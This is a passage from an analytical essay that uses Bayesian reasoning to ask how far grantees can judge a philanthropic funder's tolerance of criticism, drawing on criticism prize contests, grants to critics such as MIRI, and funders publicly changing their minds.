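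P(tolerant | renewal) = (0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

| What the grantee sees | Chance that the funder is tolerant | Expected loss from speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| Only her prior | 0.70 | $45,000 |
| The funder renewed a harsh critic's grant | 0.95 | $7,600 |
| The funder did not renew it | 0.60 | $60,600 |

Renewals follow the opposite pattern from invitations. Few funders of either type renew a harsh critic's grant, so a renewal is strong evidence of tolerance, while the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it. That evidence is weaker still if the grantee doesn't know whether the funder had a harsh critic up for renewal. If only half of funders had one, and she hears of no renewal, her belief that the funder is tolerant falls to about 0.66.

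The result depends most on the 0.05 probability that an intolerant funder renews a critic's grant. An intolerant funder that knows people are watching might renew one prominent critic's grant for show. If intolerant funders did this 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would drop to 2, the grantee's belief that the funder is tolerant would rise only to 0.82, and her expected loss would still be about $26,500. A renewal that the funder advertises is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than one she finds herself in a list of grants.

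### Prizes for criticism since 2022

Starting in 2022, several funders offered prizes for criticism. A reader of Open Philanthropy's 2018 guidance had suggested something similar, but the funders opened their prizes to almost anyone.

The largest offer came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In September 2022 the fund's leader, Nick Beckstead, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any human job. The fund estimated a 15 percent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential. An analysis that moved this estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 percent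 or above 75 percent would earn $1.5 million. The fund made similar offers for its estimate of a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2043. It also promised at least six prizes, worth $195,000 in total, even if nobody moved an estimate that far.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest's deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Some people had already done a lot of work. For example, *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), an index of entries on the EA Forum, includes an essay from November 1 that is a 47-minute read.

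Open Philanthropy announced a smaller contest the same month, partly so that this work would not go to waste, and praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism. Its AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for six essays (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or of an existential catastrophe from loss of control. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn," a sudden leap in AI abilities that some researchers fear would outrun efforts to keep AI safe. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for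 a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated risks to humanity, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview."

Earlier, in June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) had opened a broader contest for critical work on any part of effective altruism, funded by a Future Fund program. The organizers received 341 entries and divided $120,000 among 31 of them. They had also considered a $100,000 prize for work likely to cause a major change of course in the movement, but did not award it.

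GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, is a useful comparison because its estimates are specific enough for a critic to correct. *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) told entrants that excellent entries might change how GiveWell allocated millions of dollars. GiveWell received 49 entries and gave $20,000 to each of two winners, $5,000 to each of eight others and $500 to everyone else who met the requirements. It also gave $20,000 to three researchers whose earlier critique had helped to inspire the contest.

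The newest example is much smaller. In August 2026 Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds AI safety, paid for a competition about "cluelessness," the argument that we know too little about the long-run effects of our actions to prefer any of them on impartial grounds. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 essays.

| Prize | Money | Entries | Judges | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
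| Future Fund AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | Up to $1.5M per prize, probably never paid | Ended before the deadline | The fund, with outside forecasters as a check | None before the fund collapsed |
| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | $120,000 | 341 | A named panel from several organizations | Organizers reported none by the Future Fund |
| GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | $119,500 | 49 | GiveWell | Revised estimates and some methods |
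| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000, plus $75,000 outside the contest | 135 | Anonymous staff | No specific change |
| Cluelessness competition, 2026 | $7,000, with up to $50,000 withheld | 76 | Two outside researchers and the funder's grants director | Judges not significantly moved |

### Why an intolerant funder could run a prize

A prize that depends on the funder changing its mind can cost an intolerant funder less than a tolerant one. If a tolerant funder offers $1.5 million and has a 5 percent chance of being persuaded by an entry, its expected cost is $75,000. An intolerant funder offering the same prize, with a 1 percent chance of admitting that an entry had persuaded it, would expect to pay only $15,000. This is the reverse of Spence's condition, which requires the signal to cost the tolerant funder less.

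Beckstead recognized part of this problem. The fund conceded in its announcement that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. It therefore asked the company Good Judgment Inc. to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over short periods. If the fund refused an entry one of the largest prizes but the panel thought it deserved one, the fund would pay at least $200,000. This was the best design feature in any of these contests, because it took part of the decision away from the funder. But the commitment was only partial. Under the contest's terms, the fund kept final discretion over all prizes, ruled out appeals and said it would not explain individual decisions. Because the fund collapsed, nobody found out whether it would have paid for an argument it disliked.

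Open Philanthropy used its own employees as judges and kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor essays to one person's beliefs. Secrecy was a reasonable defense against entrants telling judges what they wanted to hear, though a limited one, because Open Philanthropy published the range of the judges' estimates and told entrants that its existing research broadly represented the judges' views. But the contest rewarded essays for changing the judges' beliefs, so an entrant who knew those beliefs had less reason than usual to repeat them.

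Some of this criticism was also easy to reward because the judges already disagreed about the risk. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5 percent to about 50 percent, and some of them came from the global health side of the organization. A judge who already puts the risk at 5 percent concedes little by honoring a skeptic, and colleagues who work beside that judge must be used to the disagreement.

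Funders also choose the question. Both AI contests were about the funder's premises, and neither asked whether its grants were any good or whether its staff treated applicants fairly. Vaintrob and colleagues allowed criticism of organizations but cautioned against criticizing a specific individual's actions or motives, especially without asking the person first. This probably prevented some unfair attacks, but it also discouraged the criticism that a program officer or donor would find hardest to take.

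Zvi Mowshowitz entered that contest with *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which argued that the rules welcomed criticism only within the movement's own framework and encouraged critics to soften their arguments. The essay listed 21 assumptions he thought entrants were expected to share. Many of the judges disagreed with him, and all of them had a conflict of interest, but they gave him $1,000. The award may show real openness, or it may have been an inexpensive way to look good. One judge later suggested that the contest should have encouraged more fundamental critiques and pointed to a proposal by Michael Nielsen, another prizewinner, for a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism.

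The contest, paid for with FTX money, gave no prize to the entry most directly about that money, and FTX was bankrupt within weeks of the results. The entry, by a pseudonymous author, argued that the movement's reliance on rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave it a motive to adopt convenient moral and political views, and complained about favorable coverage of him. A judge later listed it among the entries worth highlighting and agreed that relying on a few funders was an important risk, but said they did not accept all of its claims. There is no sign that the Future Fund interfered, and the essay may have been weaker than the winners.

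The cluelessness competition tests tolerance even less, because most of its options asked entrants to rebut someone else's argument. If that argument is right, it undercuts the case for almost any grant made on impartial grounds, so a successful rebuttal would reassure a funder. The organizers did say they would value essays that rejected impartial altruism altogether, provided they fit the format. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* told entrants that their arguments "could in principle" influence Macroscopic's funding priorities, but that the bar was high. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Aldred admitted that he had not thought of this when he designed the competition.

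### Publishing an attack and acting on it

One reason to take prizes seriously is that the funder publicly supports the winning criticism. Open Philanthropy spends much of its AI budget on the assumption that catastrophic risk is serious, yet it publicly awarded prizes to essays such as *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which disputes the fear that AI systems will pretend to share their developers' goals. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 payment as an award for work on AI risk, so the main donor also publicly acknowledged it.

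The choice of winners led some readers to conclude that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. One wrote of being "really quite upset" that this seemed to be happening when the problem was most urgent. A funder that cared mainly about keeping its allies in line would have avoided this confusion by choosing safer winners. It could also have held no contest, since the Future Fund's collapse gave it an easy excuse.

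A grantee can infer only so much from the choice of winners. Schukraft said that the judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes liked an essay because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected. That is a fair way to judge essays, but it let Open Philanthropy reward criticism without conceding anything. The Forecasting Research Institute was also hardly an outsider, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for its future research in December 2022, though it had not paid for the tournament itself.

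Acting on a criticism is harder to fake than publishing it, and the two best-documented contests differ in this respect. In Open Philanthropy's contest, two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs about AGI. When readers asked what had changed, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton," even among the judges. He added that the organization had no single view on these questions and had been looking for the best challenges to its outlook. His announcement doesn't identify an argument that changed a judge's estimate, or a grant that Open Philanthropy made differently as a result.

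GiveWell expected one winning entry in its contest, on water chlorination, to change its estimate of a program's cost-effectiveness by very roughly 5 to 10 percent. The earlier critique that inspired the contest argued that GiveWell should treat the benefits of deworming as fading over time. GiveWell expected this to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 percent, and thought the correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in past funding. One of its researchers went through all 49 entries and set up a system to track 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell also told entrants that it was unlikely to add or remove any recommended charity.

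A year later, GiveWell published a long answer to the other winner, Noah Haber, who had argued that its method favored programs with uncertain evidence. A funder that picks the programs with the highest estimates tends to pick some whose estimates are too high by luck. Haber wanted GiveWell to simulate the full range of possible results for each program and rank programs by a cautious figure near the bottom of that range. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* named Haber and four other entrants and said that the contest had changed GiveWell's stance. GiveWell would publish ranges for important inputs and, in some cases, for final estimates. But it rejected Haber's ranking rule because it already adjusted doubtful inputs downward and feared correcting for the same problem twice. It did not expect large shifts in its grants.

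GiveWell was slow to carry out even the part it had accepted. When a reader later asked about the plan on the EA Forum, a GiveWell researcher acknowledged that it still hadn't added the promised ranges for its final estimates and said it should. GiveWell's rejection of Haber's rule shouldn't count against it with grantees, since a tolerant funder can disagree with a critic, and GiveWell explained its reasons in enough detail for Haber to answer them. The delay matters more, because it shows why grantees should check later whether a funder has made the changes it announced.

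Open Philanthropy had a harder task than GiveWell. A critic can show that a GiveWell spreadsheet leaves out a study or miscounts a cost, and GiveWell can say how much the correction matters. A single essay is unlikely to settle when AGI will arrive. An honest judge may read 24 good finalists and barely change their mind, so the lack of a reported change is weak evidence of intolerance. But without one, the contest also gave grantees little evidence of tolerance. The cluelessness judges handled a similar result better. They withheld the outlier prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they published comments on each winner explaining what had or hadn't persuaded them.

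### How much a prize should change a grantee's mind

Suppose that 30 percent of tolerant funders and 20 percent of intolerant ones run a prize for criticism. Suppose also that 10 percent of tolerant funders and 2 percent of intolerant ones run a prize and then publicly change a decision because of an entry.

If the grantee knows that the funder has run a prize but doesn't yet know the outcome, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her belief that the funder is tolerant rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and her expected loss falls from $45,000 to about $33,300. If the funder then changes a decision, the combined ratio for the prize and the change is 5, which raises her belief from 0.70 to 0.92 and cuts her expected loss to about $11,800. The probability that a funder runs the prize and reports no such change is 20 percent if it is tolerant and 18 percent if it is not. That ratio is about 1.1, almost the same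 as for an invitation on a web page.

On these assumptions, most of the evidence comes from what the funder does after the contest. Open Philanthropy deserves somewhat more credit than the last case suggests, because it published serious attacks on its premises and accepted some confusion among its allies. GiveWell comes close to the second case, at least for technical criticism. The criticism contest is hard to place because different parties organized, judged and funded it. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential report on AI timelines by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, and Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for arguing that Open Philanthropy's $200 million in criminal justice grants had done less good than its global health grants. But the Future Fund paid them, so the awards are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy treats its critics, even though its chief of staff was a judge.

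A prize can also produce criticism by paying for it, without changing anyone's beliefs about the funder. But the amounts are too small to motivate a grantee who depends on the funder. Open Philanthropy's prize pool came to about $1,670 per submission and the criticism contest's to about $350, while the grantee in the example faces an expected loss of $45,000. Such sums are worth the effort mostly for people with little to lose, such as students, academics in other fields and researchers with secure jobs elsewhere.

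Critics with more to lose may enter if they can stay anonymous. The criticism contest accepted anonymous entries, promised that judges would step aside if they had a conflict of interest, and offered money for evaluations of specific organizations. Three of the seven runners-up had written such evaluations. Sempere signed his, and the other two, who evaluated Animal Charity Evaluators and the Centre for Effective Altruism, used anonymous accounts.

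## Grants to known critics

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote on the EA Forum on November 14, 2024 that it is "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with the organization (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed in a major way with the fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses such risks at all, and he linked to one example.

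Grants to known critics cost money, so they are better evidence of tolerance than an invitation to criticize. But a count of funded dissenters doesn't mean much unless it is compared with the share of dissenters among the people good enough to fund. Suppose that share is 30 percent and the funder has money for 2,000 people. A tolerant funder would support about 600 dissenters. An intolerant funder that gave dissenters half the chance it gave everyone else would still support about 350, and both funders could truthfully write that they had funded hundreds.

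People can also disagree with a funder without criticizing it. In the same thread, a pseudonymous commenter, titotal, described "massive social pressure" in effective altruist circles to take AI doom seriously, and thought that some people who privately consider it nonsense say something more diplomatic. Matthew Barnett, who shares some of this skepticism, replied that he had not felt maligned or censored, but that people had largely ignored his arguments. Some of the hundreds of people Muehlhauser mentioned may never have said anything in public that would test the funder's tolerance.

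### The list of outspoken grantees

Muehlhauser had also written that several grantees regularly criticize leading AI companies. Some readers doubted this, so on January 3, 2025 he posted 32 links that a colleague had collected. He called them a "convenience sample" of criticism by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. All but three were posts on X, six of them by the same person. The other three were a technical critique of Anthropic's research, a safety index that several grantees had helped to grade, and an open letter on the right to warn about AI that several had signed.

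The next day Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which Good Ventures had stopped funding, asked whether two people on the list, the journalist Kelsey Piper and the researcher Eric Neyman, were really grantees or employees. Muehlhauser's colleague checked again and found that Piper had been included by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, the section of Vox she wrote for. Sigal Samuel, another Future Perfect writer, had been included by the same mistake. Neyman's inclusion was easier to defend, since Open Philanthropy had funded his employer, the Alignment Research Center. Muehlhauser thanked Habryka and offered a similar post by an actual grantee, Matt Reardon.

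Removing two links out of 32 hardly changes the list. But the two journalists had no grant to lose, and Habryka had the impression that Future Perfect cared about being financially independent of Open Philanthropy. They therefore illustrate how independence helps people speak better than they illustrate how freely grantees can speak.

For a grantee who wants to criticize her funder, the list has a bigger limitation, because the criticism is about other organizations. Muehlhauser wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks, and that grantees and their senior staff criticized them too rarely. A grantee who attacks OpenAI is therefore doing something Muehlhauser wants more of. The same goes for Redwood Research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach while relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.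 This work was useful and may have taken courage, but it didn't test how Coefficient treats its own critics.

### When a grant to a critic is strong evidence

In the earlier example, renewing a harsh critic's grant had a likelihood ratio of 8. A real grant deserves a figure that high only if an intolerant funder would have been very unlikely to make it, which depends on several conditions:

- **The critic spoke first, and the funder knew.** A funder that learns about the criticism only after it has paid hasn't decided anything about it.
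- **The criticism was about the funder**, meaning its strategy, its decisions, its staff or its donors. Disputing its premises counts for something, but grantmakers hear arguments about AI risk all day and may even enjoy them.
- **The sum mattered to the critic.** A token grant is a cheap way to look tolerant. For scale, Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025, which works out at about $1.8 million each.
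- **The grant left the critic free to continue.** General support pays for whatever an organization decides to do, including its public statements, while a grant for one project can keep a critic busy with something else.
- **The funder renewed the grant after fresh criticism.** Someone who makes a first grant may hope that the critic will soften. Someone who renews it after another attack knows that she hasn't.

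Few grants will meet all of these conditions, but a grant that misses one can still be some evidence of tolerance. If the grant was small, for instance, an intolerant funder could more easily have made it, so a grantee should lower the likelihood ratio.

### A skeptic's benchmark at Princeton

Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 to Princeton University for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and coauthor of *AI Snake Oil*. He is among the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe and argues that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. The grant was for a benchmark to measure how well AI systems can do AI research and development. The project came through an open request for proposals on testing AI agents at consequential real-world tasks.

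Whoever approved this grant almost certainly knew Narayanan's views. The grant fits Muehlhauser's description of funding people who doubt the premises, and it is substantial, at about half the size of Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025. But Narayanan is a tenured professor, so his salary doesn't depend on the funder's approval. The grant also pays for measurement, which people on both sides of the argument want. Those who fear a catastrophe often expect it to come after AI systems take over AI research, so they want to know how close that is.

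An intolerant funder would have a reason to prefer Narayanan for this job. If a benchmark built by a prominent skeptic showed AI systems doing research well, other skeptics would find the result hard to dismiss. The grant is decent evidence that doubting AI catastrophe does not disqualify an applicant from funding for technical work. It is weak evidence of how Coefficient would treat a grantee who published an attack on its strategy and then asked for general support.

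### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a harder case. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it was among the first groups to work on making advanced AI safe. It concentrated on technical research for about two decades, but has more recently turned to "raising an alarm" about the race to superintelligence, as it put it in a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025).

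Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in August 2016, followed an unusually thorough review. Four technical advisors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), and eight outside academics helped review five recent results that MIRI had chosen. A program officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce AI risk. It compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It therefore refused a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

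In the write-up, Open Philanthropy also said it thought that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It mentioned instances of unprofessional behavior as well. The stated worry was damage to the field, which a funder of AI safety work can reasonably count as part of the merits, though a nervous grantee might read the criticism as a warning to be polite. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI's unusual pessimism as a reason to fund it, because it wanted some people in the field to look for ways that standard approaches could fail.

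The later grants were much larger:

| Date | Sum | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 for a year | Strong reservations about the research, but some value in MIRI's influence and different approach |
| October 2017 | $3.75M over three years | Still skeptical, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one result |
| February 2019 | $2.65M over two years | Same pros and cons, with the sum set by a committee |
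| February 2020 | $7.70M over two years | Same pros and cons, with the sum set by a committee |

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* states that Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy still doubted the research, but thought it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* introduced the committee, which pooled its members' judgments to arrive at a figure. By 2020, the two active grants covered roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020).

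The 2020 grant was to include $1.46 million from another donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only the remaining $6.24 million. But Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo. According to an update to Karnofsky (2019), *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Moskovitz and Tuna paid for everything in the end. So the largest of these grants came entirely from the main donors.

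These grants clearly met two of the conditions, since the sums were vital to MIRI and nearly all the money was for general support. But they lack a record of MIRI attacking its funder beforehand. In the documents from these years, most of the criticism is of MIRI by Open Philanthropy. MIRI did dispute the review. It had predicted that without much more discussion, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy's grant page linked to this prediction and to MIRI's later comments. The grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy would fund research it doubted, by people who disagreed with its assessment, but weaker evidence of how it would treat an accuser.

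### Yudkowsky's criticism and Moskovitz's $10 million

MIRI's staff have since been blunt about the funder. Yudkowsky published a long attack on Ajeya Cotra's timelines report in December 2021, as the last of the grants was running out. Yudkowsky (2025) went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published on December 20. He argued that Open Philanthropy had reached bad conclusions about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these beliefs had controlled the money. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 median estimate of about 30 years to AGI and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that put the risk at about 5 percent. In a comment reply, he called such estimates "facially absurd and wrong and ultimately self-serving."

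Yudkowsky also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's would determine MIRI's chances of funding. If he remembers correctly, MIRI faced pressure to conform, which can arise without any retaliation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who claimed some inside knowledge, thought Yudkowsky's summary of the organization's views was reasonable but left out a lot. The commenter did not think those views had made much difference to grants for technical research.

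Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, has also criticized Open Philanthropy's entanglements, speaking for himself. He objected to Anthropic's conduct as well, but said effective altruism had probably still done more good than harm on AI risk.

Then, in early 2026, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) places the gift shortly after another donor's offer in January, so it probably arrived within weeks or a few months of Yudkowsky's post. It was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI, and almost three times the $3.4 million MIRI had just raised in its first fundraiser in six years. Together with the fundraiser and the other donor's $2.9 million, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI said it could now hire with more confidence and pursue ambitious plans, and mentioned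 no conditions on the money.

| Grant | What the critic had criticized | Did the money matter? | Freedom to continue | Renewal after fresh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton benchmark | Premises about AI risk | To the project, less to Narayanan himself | Money for one project | Single project grant |
| MIRI, 2016–2020 | The funder's premises and its review of MIRI | Yes, up to 60 percent of the budget | Mostly general support | Three larger grants, but no known attack on the funder between them |
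| MIRI, 2026 | The funder's beliefs and their hold over its grants | Yes, more than the whole fundraising target | No conditions mentioned | Too early to tell |

The 2026 gift is the best example in the public record of a large payment to a harsh critic of this funder. Two things weaken it as evidence of tolerance. Moskovitz may have decided before Yudkowsky posted, although he almost certainly knew Yudkowsky's opinion of Open Philanthropy by then. The gift also came from Moskovitz by name, whereas Yudkowsky had criticized the grantmaker's staff and their reports. A donor may not mind an attack on his advisers, and may even agree with it. The gift is therefore better evidence that Moskovitz tolerates critics of his grantmaker than that Coefficient tolerates critics of itself.

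Yudkowsky wouldn't accept a grant to a critic as an answer. He wrote that tolerating dissent by inviting dissenters to give talks or come to parties was beside the point. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines and greater fear of ruin had been allowed to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that in a 2017 exercise the median researcher at the university's Future of Humanity Institute expected AGI in 2034. This was a good answer to Yudkowsky's charge against "Oxford EAs," but it doesn't show who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

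His test is about whether criticism accomplishes anything. A grantee deciding whether to speak up weighs the benefit against her expected loss, and grants to critics should mainly change her estimate of the loss. If critics are funded but never influence how the funder spends, she can reasonably decide that speaking up is safe but not worth the effort.

### Mild critics and useful ones

A funder that wants to look tolerant can choose which critics to support, and it will prefer those who are polite, share most of its outlook and complain about details. Even MIRI, despite its pessimism, seemed to Open Philanthropy in 2016 "particularly well-aligned with our values." A grantee should therefore pay more attention to the harshest critic a funder supports than to the number of critics, and compare her own criticism with that critic's.

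The gift to MIRI meets this standard well, because accusing a funder of self-serving beliefs is serious criticism. But Yudkowsky is famous, and many people would have noticed if MIRI had suffered for what he wrote. A researcher with a $100,000 grant and no audience doesn't have that protection. She would learn more from seeing the funder renew the grant of someone as obscure as she is who had been as rude as Yudkowsky, though she will rarely hear about such a case.

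The funder may also have supported the critic because her work was worth funding. This doesn't count against the funder, but it makes the grant weaker evidence of tolerance. Suppose the critic runs the only lab that can do something the funder badly needs. A tolerant funder might support her 95 percent of the time, and an intolerant one 70 percent of the time, because it needs the work despite its grudge. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4. If her work is instead borderline, a tolerant funder might support her half the time and an intolerant one 10 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 5.

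Borderline cases are the best test because a small grudge is enough to decide them. The first MIRI grant was borderline. Open Philanthropy wrote that it could see a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on the amount that it thought would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI." If someone there had wanted to punish MIRI for being undiplomatic, they could have cited the research review as a respectable reason to offer nothing. The $500,000 grant is therefore better evidence than its size suggests, at least of tolerance for an awkward grantee. The Princeton grant is harder to judge because Open Philanthropy didn't explain how close the decision was.

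### Grants that buy silence

A more cynical explanation is that the funder pays a critic to stop criticizing it. The funder doesn't need a gag clause. Once 60 percent of an organization's budget comes from one funder, its staff can see that criticizing that funder again might lose them the money. A critic may hold back for this reason even when the funder is tolerant and would be sorry to learn of it.

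The critic's behavior after the grant helps to distinguish these cases. In the earlier version of the renewal example where intolerant funders sometimes renew a critic's grant for show, the likelihood ratio of a renewal is 2. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70 percent of critics keep criticizing a tolerant funder after a renewal, while the rest get busy, change their minds or feel grateful. Suppose also that only 20 percent keep criticizing an intolerant funder, because it chooses critics it expects to quiet down.

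| What another grantee sees | Chance that the funder is tolerant | Her expected loss from speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| Only her prior | 0.70 | $45,000 |
| The funder renewed a critic's grant | 0.82 | $26,500 |
| It did, and the critic kept criticizing | 0.94 | $8,700 |
| It did, and the critic went quiet | 0.64 | $54,500 |

If the critic goes quiet after the funder renews the grant, the grantee ends up slightly more worried than she was before the renewal. This holds only if intolerant funders are fairly willing to pay for silence. With the original ratio of 8, a renewal followed by silence would still be reassuring.

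Continued criticism is informative partly because the critic knows more than outsiders. She has talked to the program officer, read the terms of the grant and perhaps heard hints. If she keeps criticizing, she either doesn't expect to suffer for it or doesn't care, and other grantees should try to work out which. A critic who has just received several years of funding may not care for a while, so another renewal would be more convincing than her continued criticism.

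Silence is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that he had been giving his critique in private when people asked, and felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it. He said he had not engaged much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause. The dates alone might instead suggest that its funding had kept him quiet until the money ran out. His 2021 attack on Cotra's report counts against that suspicion, though it came late in the grant period, when MIRI had little of the money left to lose.

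The 2026 gift will be a better test. Yudkowsky said in December that he needed to write up his full account of what effective altruism had got wrong, and invited people to correct his facts first. If he publishes it and Moskovitz or Coefficient later supports MIRI again, other grantees will have a case that meets every condition. If he never publishes it, they won't know whether the money was part of the reason, because he may have found the corrections persuasive or had more urgent things to write.

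### Why refusing a critic is weak evidence

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of opportunities it sees, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. This is a convenient claim for a funder to make, but a plausible one. In a later comment, after the organization became Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser listed reasons why groups it thinks are performing well can still lack money. Some want to diversify their funders. Some could use more money productively, but not as productively as the alternatives. Others told Coefficient of a new need soon after it last funded them, or are waiting for an investigator to have time.

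Suppose a tolerant funder accepts 10 percent of new applications from critics and an intolerant one accepts 2 percent. A refusal is then only 1.09 times as likely from the intolerant funder, and it lowers a grantee's belief that the funder is tolerant from 0.70 to 0.68. An acceptance is 5 times as likely from the tolerant funder, and it raises that belief from 0.70 to 0.92. On these numbers, about 19 refusals would offset the evidence from one grant.

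Repeated refusals are stronger evidence than a single one. If the same funder turned down ten critics and accepted none, her belief would fall to about 0.50, assuming the decisions were independent. But she would have to know about all ten, and rejected applicants often keep quiet. She may also hear mostly from those who blame their own criticism for the rejection, and they aren't a fair sample. A comparison would be more useful, such as a critic losing funding while similar groups with similar results keep theirs, or staff encouraging a renewal until the critic publishes something.

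An outsider can conclude little from a gap in a critic's funding, and MIRI is an example. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's website still appeared to list a 2020 grant as its most recent to MIRI. Nothing public shows that MIRI asked for a renewal and was refused. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, had received substantial support from cryptocurrency donors in boom years, and was changing its strategy. The gap is still easy to read as retaliation, because Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report shortly before the 2020 grant was due to end.

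## Public changes of mind credited to critics

Yudkowsky objected to grants for critics because a funder can pay dissenters and still ignore them. A funder can answer this objection with a credited update, meaning a public change of mind in which it says it was wrong, names the person who persuaded it, and changes something outsiders can check, such as a grant.

Each part is harder for an intolerant funder than for a tolerant one. Admitting an error is embarrassing, especially for a funder that takes criticism as an insult. Naming the critic raises her standing, so more people will listen the next time she attacks the funder, and she can object if the funder has misdescribed her argument. Moving money disappoints someone who liked the old plan, and few funders would do that just for show.

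The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for the grantee with a $300,000 grant at stake, whose expected loss from speaking up starts at $45,000. Each probability is the chance that a funder goes at least as far as that row describes.

| How far the funder goes | Probability if tolerant | Probability if intolerant | Likelihood ratio | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits an error | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.4 | $34,600 |
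| Also names the critic | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | $22,000 |
| Also moves money | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | $10,000 |

As with renewals, the lack of such an update is only weak evidence against tolerance. If the grantee knew that her funder had never done what the last row describes, her belief that it is tolerant would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. An admission can also reassure people directly, as it did in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment with managers.

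### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The best-documented example is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy. He first heard the Singularity Institute's ideas about AI risk in 2007. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he was "open to changing my mind in either direction."

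In May 2012 Karnofsky explained his doubts at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, one that matched what humans want. Karnofsky thought that launching such an AI would have more than a 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the theory, because a small error anywhere could be fatal.

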